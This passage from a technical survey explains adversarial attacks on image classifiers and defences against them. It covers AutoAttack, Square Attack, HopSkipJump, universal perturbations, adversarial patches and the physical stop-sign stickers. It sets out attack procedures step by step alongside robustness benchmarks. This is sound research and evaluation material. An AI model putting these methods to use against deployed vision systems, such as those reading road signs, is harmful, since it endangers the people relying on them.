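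The attack reached its target every time on the undefended networks tested. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 change for a randomly chosen target was 0.33, well within the 0.5 that RobustBench allows. The attack also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But the attack is slow. In the comparison of loss functions, it ran 20 rounds of binary search on each picture, with 10,000 steps per round, although 1,000 were usually enough to get within 5% of the best result.

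### Choosing the loss

The logarithmic loss that most networks train on, called the cross-entropy, is also the obvious choice for an attack. Its weakness shows in its gradient:

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

When the network gives the correct class y a probability p_y close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0. All the terms of the gradient are then tiny, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD had little effect. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted class, made the same attack much more effective.

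Carlini and Wagner had already found that the choice of loss function matters when they compared seven of them on handwritten digits. Cross-entropy and a loss based on the difference between logits both reached every target, but cross-entropy needed an average change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit difference. Three functions based on probabilities reached the target only 44% to 55% of the time. Probabilities barely change near the original picture but change quickly near the decision boundary, so a value of c that suits the start of the search is far too large at the end.

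A difference between logits avoids the vanishing probabilities, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 2. The DLR loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. If a designer multiplies all the logits by 100, the DLR loss stays at −0.25, while the plain difference changes from −2 to −200 and the cross-entropy gradient disappears.

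They ran attacks with each loss on 43 defended models. The table gives average robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. "Fixed steps" is the version of PGD that most often did best, and "automatic steps" is their own Auto-PGD.

| Loss | Fixed steps | Automatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Difference between logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

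On average, replacing the cross-entropy loss mattered more than improving the step size. The plain difference loss and the DLR loss performed similarly overall, but on individual models the plain difference was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy is still worth including because it did best against defences whose outputs are partly random.

### Choosing the step size, steps and restarts

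The step size has to suit the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 for training on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255. Those steps add up to 14/255, so an attack that starts near one side of the ball can get most of the way across. With steps of 0.5/255, it could move only 3.5/255 and would need many more steps to search the same space. If the steps are too large, the attack keeps jumping over the best points.

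More steps don't necessarily make the attack stronger. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes. The loss stopped rising after a few steps except at very small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. Withstanding 1,000 steps of PGD is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, unless the tester also shows that the loss was still rising.

Auto-PGD's only setting is the number of steps. It searches widely at first, with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and narrows the search by halving the step size when progress slows. It also adds some of the previous movement to each new step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if it didn't halve the step size at the last check and the best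 loss hasn't improved since. It then returns to the best point found so far.

Restarts help when different starting points lead to different results, as in the MNIST table, where 20 starts of 40 steps did better than one start of 100 steps. They also multiply the computation required. With a fixed amount of computation, a tester may do better by targeting several wrong classes in turn. Croce and Hein compared five random starts of an untargeted attack with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. With the DLR loss, the targeted runs reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons on photographs, in one case to 35.93% instead of 48.41%. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

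### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench uses:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change by treating the decision boundary as locally flat, also aimed at nine classes.
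- Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combination can find more errors than any single attack. The table shows this for three CIFAR-10 defences, by the groups of Carmon, Pang and Xiao, and for the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues. All figures are percentages of pictures still classified correctly.

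| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Defenders' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Mądry (MNIST) | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

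Someone who attacked Pang's model with only the cross-entropy loss would have found it hard to fool, but an attack using another loss fooled it every time. FAB failed completely on Xiao's model, where the attack without gradients did best. Of the four attacks, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model.

In all, they tested 49 deterministic models, using the same settings throughout. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the defenders had reported, and the exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8.

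AutoAttack became standard in large part because its settings are fixed. Before that, each group chose and tuned its own attacks, and a group testing its own defence might stop tuning once the defence looked strong. Croce and Hein found unreliable evaluations even in papers that tried to follow published guidelines. When everyone runs the same attack, readers can compare scores because no defence looks better just from being tested with weaker settings.

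However, no fixed test suits every new defence. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, but a tester still needs adaptive attacks designed for the particular model.

### Attacks without gradients

Outside attackers usually can't compute the model's gradients. A tester who can should also try attacks that don't rely on them, because some defences hide the gradients.

An attacker can make adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target. Mądry and colleagues found that the success of this approach depends on the substitute. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a direct PGD attack with seven steps reduced this to 50.0%. When they made the adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. When they used a copy trained only on ordinary pictures, the attack had almost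 no effect, and accuracy was 86.0%.

An attack that works well on the substitute doesn't always transfer well. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss was about as effective as ordinary PGD when run directly on the target, leaving 46.8% accuracy, but it left 78.7% when transferred from the separately trained copy. Carlini and Wagner suggest raising κ for transfer, so that the substitute is confidently wrong and small differences between the networks matter less.

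Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, point out that a good substitute model often requires careful design or part of the original training data. Attackers who have neither can query the target model directly. Their options then depend on whether the model returns a score for each class or only a label.

When the attacker can see the model's scores, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. Its ℓ∞ attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by ε. It then picks a random square and sets the change across the whole square to +ε or −ε in each colour channel. It keeps the square if the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival shrinks, and otherwise discards it. The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 × 50 pixels in one that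 is 224 pixels wide, and later squares are smaller.

Square changes work well against image networks because the first layer usually combines small square blocks of neighbouring pixels. A solid square fills many of these blocks completely, while the same number of scattered pixels fills few or none. On an ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with solid squares and stripes, but 401 when it changed scattered pixels independently.

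Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on three undefended ImageNet networks with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. It failed on at most 0.3% of the pictures and needed an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network. The stripes alone made one network misclassify more than half of the pictures. On defended CIFAR-10 networks, Square Attack is usually weaker than gradient attacks. But it did far better than PGD against the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues when the limit was an ℓ2 distance of 2, an exception to the idea that PGD finds nearly all adversarial examples. PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy, while Square Attack left 16.7% in a single run.

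HopSkipJump needs only the label. It works as follows:

1. Start from a picture that the model already gets wrong, for example the original with heavy noise.
2. Use a binary search between this picture and the original to find a point on the decision boundary.
3. Make many tiny random changes u_b at that point and record φ_b = +1 if the answer is wrong, or −1 if it is right.
4. Average the directions as (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b, where B is the number of random changes. The average points roughly where the gradient would.
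5. Take a step in that direction, return to the boundary with another binary search towards the original, and repeat.

Each round brings the picture closer to the original. The older Boundary Attack also makes random changes, but discards those that restore the correct answer. Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJump uses those failed changes too, since they show which directions to avoid. In tests that *Back in Black* (2021) summarises, HopSkipJump found smaller changes and succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack and another label-only method.

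An attacker still learns much less from labels than from scores. Thirty rounds of 100 random changes each take 3,000 queries, plus those for the binary searches. In 2019 Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so the rate limit alone would not have stopped such an attack, but a service that checks for many similar pictures might notice it. The method also assumes that the attacker can change every input value freely, which is true of pixels but not of the fields in a network record.

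A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer on most pictures, so it needs no queries at the time of the attack. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). Their method goes through a set of pictures and adds the current pattern to each one. If the network's answer doesn't change, the method finds the smallest extra change that would change it, adds that to the pattern and projects the result back into the ball. With a limit of 10 grey levels, patterns made this way changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on more than three-quarters of new photographs. An attacker can prepare one such pattern on a substitute network and add it to any picture. The pattern usually has to be larger than a change made for one picture, because it must work on many.

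The results below come from different networks and limits, so they show the cost and rough strength of each attack but don't rank them.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost per picture | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | 1 gradient | 56.1% accuracy left on a defended CIFAR-10 network |
| PGD | Gradients | 20 gradients | 45.8% left on the same network |
| Carlini-Wagner | Gradients | Thousands of gradients | Every target reached on undefended networks |
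| Transfer | A similar network | 1 submission | 64.2% or 86.0% left on the defended CIFAR-10 network, depending on the substitute |
| Square Attack | Scores | 31 to 197 queries on average | At least 99.7% success on undefended ImageNet networks |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | About 3,000 queries for 30 rounds of 100 | Smaller changes than the Boundary Attack |
| Universal perturbation | A similar network | None once the pattern exists | Over three-quarters of answers changed on undefended ImageNet networks |

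### The same attack in different libraries

Most testers download an attack rather than write it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of software matters by running 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on up to nine networks. Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the network per picture, including both passes to compute an answer and passes to compute a gradient.

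They scored each attack's "optimality", meaning how close it came to the smallest successful changes that any of the attacks had found. They plotted robust accuracy against ε and measured the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. If an attack that never worked would have an area of 9, the best results combined have an area of 3, and the tested attack has an area of 4.5, then the tested attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%.

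Different implementations of the same attack could get very different scores. Auto-PGD under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in ART, a widely used library. The ART version started from five random points instead of one. To find the smallest change, the benchmark ran the attack at one ε after another, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the search reached the smaller values. A tester with one fixed ε and plenty of time might not have this problem.

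On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% for ℓ∞, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss, and AdvLib used the DLR loss. Code from an attack's inventors is therefore not always the safest choice.

An attack can have a high success rate despite such problems. With no limit on ε, the ART version fooled the networks on 98.8% of pictures, but it made much larger changes than necessary. At a realistic ε, many of those pictures would have counted as robust. Cinà and colleagues also found that many implementations return the last picture they produced, even if an earlier one was better, and that several crash on certain inputs.

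Nearly all of the highest-scoring attacks separated the gradient's direction from its size, as FGSM does by taking its sign, and none used a fixed step size. No attack scored 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to inspect an attack's implementation before relying on it. A simple check is to run it on a public model with known results and compare the success rate and the size of the changes. The test report should give the library and its version, the loss, the step size, and the number of steps and restarts.

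## Defending against pixel-level attacks

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights so that small pixel changes are less likely to alter its answer. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common answer, and diffusion purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the network classifies the picture. Of the three, only randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness to small pixel changes, but adversarially trained networks rank highest on the RobustBench leaderboard.

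### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss even on the worst picture in the norm ball around each one:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network, δ is the attacker's change, and E is the average over the training pictures x and their labels y. The attacker's task is the maximum and the trainer's is the minimum. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with PGD:

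1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each picture with PGD, using the network's current weights. On CIFAR-10, a common choice is 10 steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, with their original labels.
4. Change the weights so that this loss falls.
5. Repeat with the next batch. Each batch needs new attacks, because the old ones exploited weights that have since changed.

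Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a round of training with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same design.

Many of the best models are trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean picture plus β times a penalty for answering differently on the attacked one. A larger β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but the best value depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tried several values on a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Raising β from 3 to 6 cut clean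 accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and also slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

The amount of training data matters much more. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and a network can learn to withstand attacks on those but not on new ones. Researchers therefore add pictures made by an image generator. When Wu and colleagues trained their network only on the original pictures, it classified 77.2% of clean test pictures and 56.9% of attacked ones correctly. With nine generated pictures for every real one, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

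Adversarial training is less effective with a small compute budget. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained ResNet-18, a small network, for 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 data. It reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 44.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They also tested seven published add-ons meant to improve such networks. Two raised accuracy under 20-step PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. Their own add-on gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack, so the AutoAttack figures are a better basis for comparing add-ons.

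### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same within some ℓ2 distance of a given picture. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy and answer with the most common class, say "frog".
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label "frog".
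4. If p is above 0.5, the answer stays "frog" for every picture within the ℓ2 distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no guarantee.

In a normal distribution, a share p of the values lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance d. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may cross the decision boundary. The probability of "frog" falls most if the boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it, in which case it drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, moving the picture by 0.3 leaves a probability of at least 75%. At a distance of R the worst-case probability is 50%, and another class could win the vote only beyond that distance. This one-sided form of the guarantee needs only p, because it assumes that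 a single rival class gets all the remaining probability.

The noise is random, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "frog", we can be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that label is at least 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the guarantee then covers changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The harmless brightening of 20/255 from the earlier example moves a 32 × 32 colour picture by 4.35, nearly seven times the guaranteed distance. The classifier may still label the brighter frog correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The guarantee covers uniform brightening only up to just under 3/255, and it doesn't cover the whole standard ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10, which reaches as far as 1.74.

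More samples increase R only a little. If all of 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, p would be about 0.99993 at the same confidence, and R would be 1.9. More noise also increases R, as long as the classifier can still recognise the picture. Covering a distance of 4.35 with p = 0.9 would require a σ of about 3.4, more than three times the range from black to white, and that much noise would hide almost all of the frog.

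An ordinary network performs poorly on noisy pictures, so developers either train it on them or first run each noisy copy through a program that removes the noise. The method also requires thousands of passes through the network for every picture.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. In diffusion purification, it cleans pictures before classification:

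1. Add random noise to the incoming picture, with the aim of drowning out any adversarial pattern.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in small steps, which moves the picture towards what ordinary pictures look like.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Diffusion purification does not require retraining the classifier, and it isn't designed for one particular norm. The main difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. More noise makes clean and attacked pictures harder to tell apart, but it also removes detail. With too much noise, the diffusion model may turn a picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog.

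*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise than earlier methods and then steers the cleaned picture back towards the original. The steering has to stop before the last steps. When it continued to the end, robust accuracy fell close to zero, because the diffusion model restored the adversarial pattern along with the rest of the picture.

Purification is slow. On one H100, a powerful graphics processor, NADD took 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture, while an earlier method that cleans each picture eight times took 47 seconds. A service that receives a million pictures a day would need about 13 H100s for NADD and about 540 for the earlier method.

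The measured robustness of these systems depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, NADD was about 91% accurate on clean images and 71% accurate under AutoAttack, but only 60% accurate under a PGD attack that averaged its gradients over many random runs. For adversarially trained networks in the same comparison, AutoAttack was the stronger test. The 60% figure is the better guide for NADD because purification gives partly random answers, which is one of the reasons RobustBench excludes a model. Both robust accuracy figures come from a sample of 512 images. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, NADD's robust accuracy was 44.23%.

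*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight purifiers on pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly with and without each purifier. PGD aimed only at the classifier did little damage after purification. Against DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, it succeeded 6.0% of the time at a limit of 4/255, while an adaptive attack that also took purification into account succeeded 63.6% of the time. Across all eight purifiers, the average success rate was 16.5% for the classifier-only attack and 79.5% for the adaptive one.

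Computing gradients through a full diffusion purifier can take too much memory, so Wang and colleagues built a simple adaptive attack around a substitute purifier that removed the noise in only three steps. They averaged the gradient over five random runs and took 40 PGD steps, which required 2.3 minutes per picture. The attack never queried the purifiers it was meant to defeat, but it used the weights of the classifier behind them, so the test doesn't show how well an attacker without those weights would do.

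They also attacked four adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ten steps of PGD. With full access to the weights, the attack succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of pictures, depending on the network. Adversarial examples made on one of these networks and tried on another succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. These results are not exactly comparable with those for the purifiers, which all shared one classifier and faced more attack steps. Even so, the difference is large enough to make adversarial training the safer choice against an attacker who knows the system.

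### How robust the best models are

*VanillaBench* compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. For each category, the table lists the adversarially trained model with the highest robust accuracy, and the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model on the same data. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
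|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the best entry is a large improvement on the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues, which kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can still make the best entry misclassify about a quarter of the test pictures, even though the task has only ten classes.

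The newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a larger vision transformer with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is 0.3 points lower than that of the best RobustBench entry, but its clean accuracy is about 2 points higher, which makes it the better choice for most purposes. They trained it for 10,000 passes through the data, five times as many as the leading network they compared it with.

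### The loss of clean accuracy

An adversarially trained network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than a normally trained one, partly because it learns to ignore non-robust features, which help to classify those pictures.

The size of the loss depends on which ordinary model the robust one is compared with. Across all the robust ImageNet models, VanillaBench found an average loss of 17.9 points against the best ordinary model and 8.5 points against an ordinary model of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average losses were 12.0 and 7.9 points. The 7.9-point figure covers only 41 of the 98 models, because many designs have no published ordinary version.

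Robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to. On ImageNet, their average clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8/255, the model that lost the least was 4.3 points behind the best ordinary model. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

Goodfellow's break-even calculation for ImageNet can be repeated for any pair of models. If g is the loss of clean accuracy, r is the robust accuracy, and the ordinary model fails under every attack, the robust model makes fewer mistakes once the share of attacks among its inputs exceeds

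g / (g + r)

For the best ImageNet entry and the best ordinary model, the threshold is 12.2 / (12.2 + 62.1), or about 16%. Few services receive that many attacks. But against a typical ordinary model on the ImageNet leaderboard, which has a clean accuracy of 82.6%, the threshold is only about 6%. The threshold also falls if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much, r is multiplied by ten, and the threshold against the best ordinary model falls to about 2%.

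### What more data and computing power could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still so low. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E stays the same. B and E depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

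The formula made useful predictions at scales Bartoldson and colleagues could test. It suggested that the leading network of the time was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size on more pictures, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best network, trained with more computation, reached 73.71%.

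The formula predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfectly realistic pictures. Matching people would take an estimated 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the study's best network. The prediction is uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data, and it assumes that training methods do not improve. Still, it shows that simply making the same networks larger is not a practical solution.

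The ceiling may partly reflect a flaw in the benchmark, since an attack within the norm ball can change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

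If people had classified all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Three labellers from the team that built the network are too few to measure the human limit precisely. Some of the pictures were also hard to label even before the attack, since the labellers made mistakes on the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was still 25% lower on the attacked versions, and the main finding agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues found for handwritten digits. A score of 100% on this benchmark would therefore be a bad sign, because some of the original labels no longer fit the attacked pictures.

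Ordinary training on more data also makes networks somewhat harder to fool, at least with visible changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They added noise, geometric masks and other visible changes, or used pictures in unusual styles, rather than using norm-ball attacks or gradients. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 points with ten times as much training data and by 13.4 points with a model ten times as large.

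These two figures come from separate fits, and models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the figures don't separate the effect of data from that of size. From the smallest training set to the largest, the fitted success rate fell only from about 36% to 23%. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as much data, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute partly to its carefully selected training images. Among ordinary models, the one with the most training data is therefore not necessarily the most robust.

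### Choosing a defence

If an attacker can crop or recolour a picture as easily as make small pixel changes, the developer should deal with cropping and recolouring before adopting any of these three defences.

Adversarial training is the best default when attackers control the pixels and the share of attacks is above the threshold. It requires a lot of extra computation during training but none when classifying. A team with a small budget can start from a published robust model instead of training its own, although the attacker can then download the same weights. The 5.8% transfer rate that Wang and colleagues measured may not hold in that case, because it applies to networks of different designs, and a fine-tuned copy is much more similar to its original.

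Randomised smoothing suits systems that make few decisions and need a guarantee for each one. For example, a system could accept an answer automatically when the certified radius R is at least 0.5 and pass every other picture to a person. This works only if changes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 are a realistic threat and someone has time to check the rest.

A developer might consider purification if they cannot retrain the classifier, for instance because it belongs to a supplier, and can accept a delay of a second or more per picture. Before relying on it, they should test it with an attack that computes gradients through the purifier or a faster substitute, and averages them over several random runs. Wang and colleagues found that attacks appeared to have almost no effect on DiffPure until they used this method.

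## Attacking cameras with physical objects, patches and light

The pixel-level attacks described so far edit the network's input directly. Someone attacking a camera usually can't do that, but they can put a sticker on a sign, wear a printed shirt or shine a light. The printer, weather, viewing angle and camera then change almost every pixel before the network receives the picture.

### Why a printed attack often fails

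*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether adversarial pictures still work after being printed and photographed. The researchers used an office printer and a phone, and limited changes to 16 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. They chose pictures that an ImageNet network had confidently misclassified before printing. The network correctly classified only 5.1% of the photographed pictures made with FGSM, a one-step attack. For attacks that took many small steps, it correctly classified 60% when the attack aimed for any wrong answer and 87.5% when it aimed for the class the network considered least likely.

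The most precise digital attack was therefore the least reliable once printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. When they altered the image files directly, changes in brightness and contrast barely weakened the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the many-step examples. If an attack raises one pixel by 16 and lowers its neighbour by 16, for example, blur that averages the two cancels the change.

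In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) add that a camera may not register very faint changes and that printers can't reproduce every colour. An attacker also can't alter the background behind a road sign, and that background changes as the car moves.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, build these disturbances into the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the version x′ of an object x that maximises

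E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here y* is the class the attacker wants, t is a random combination of angle, distance, lighting and noise, and E is the average over many such combinations. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original: d measures the visible difference, and λ sets how much it counts. The attack works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random views, for example 40.
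2. Apply them to the current version of the object and compute the average gradient.
3. Change the object's colours a little in that direction.
4. Repeat with new views.

A pattern that gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from the side has an average log probability of −2.31. A pattern that gives it 0.6 from both has an average of −0.51, so the method ranks the second pattern, which works from both directions, higher.

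Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered colours and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The network, whose weights they knew, labelled unaltered prints correctly. It labelled the altered turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2. It labelled the altered baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong answer in 31 and was right in 10. An attack that has to work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger change to the object.

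### Patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their attack replaces one part of the picture completely and leaves the rest alone. They chose the patch p that maximises

E[log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A rotates and scales the patch by t and places it at location l in picture x. The average runs over many pictures as well as many positions, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene.

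In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the patch, printed as a sticker, next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They explain that an ImageNet network has to give a single label to a scene that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick the most prominent one. The patch stood out more than real objects do, and pictures of an actual toaster worked much less well. The patch had some effect on a phone app with an unknown network, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

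Patches fall far outside the usual norm ball. A square patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 picture is about 32 pixels wide and contains 3,072 colour values. If each value changes by 0.5, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5, about 32 times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. The ℓ2 distance is about 28, compared with at most 6.1 for any picture inside that ℓ∞ ball. Adversarial training inside the ball therefore includes nothing like this patch, even though the patch leaves 98% of the picture unchanged.

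### Early tests on signs, glasses and clothes

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on eyeglass frames to make a face recognition network mistake the wearer for a chosen person. The network made this mistake in 16% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the wearer and the target. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the pose, distance and lighting hardly varied in these tests.

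They chose road signs as a harder case. Their attack used real photographs of signs from different distances and angles as well as simulated changes, and it altered only areas of the sign where the alterations could pass for graffiti. It also penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. The table gives the share of pictures in which the network classified a stop sign as the speed limit the attackers had chosen.

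| Change to the stop sign | Network | Fixed camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a full-size poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers forming graffiti words | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | German signs, US stop sign | 80% | 87.5% |

The fixed camera took pictures from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres from the sign and up to 60 degrees to the side. The car drove straight towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour. The conditions favoured the attack, because Eykholt and colleagues had trained both networks themselves and cropped every picture by hand. With rougher cropping, the black and white stickers produced the intended wrong label only 70% of the time on the US network and 60% on the German one.

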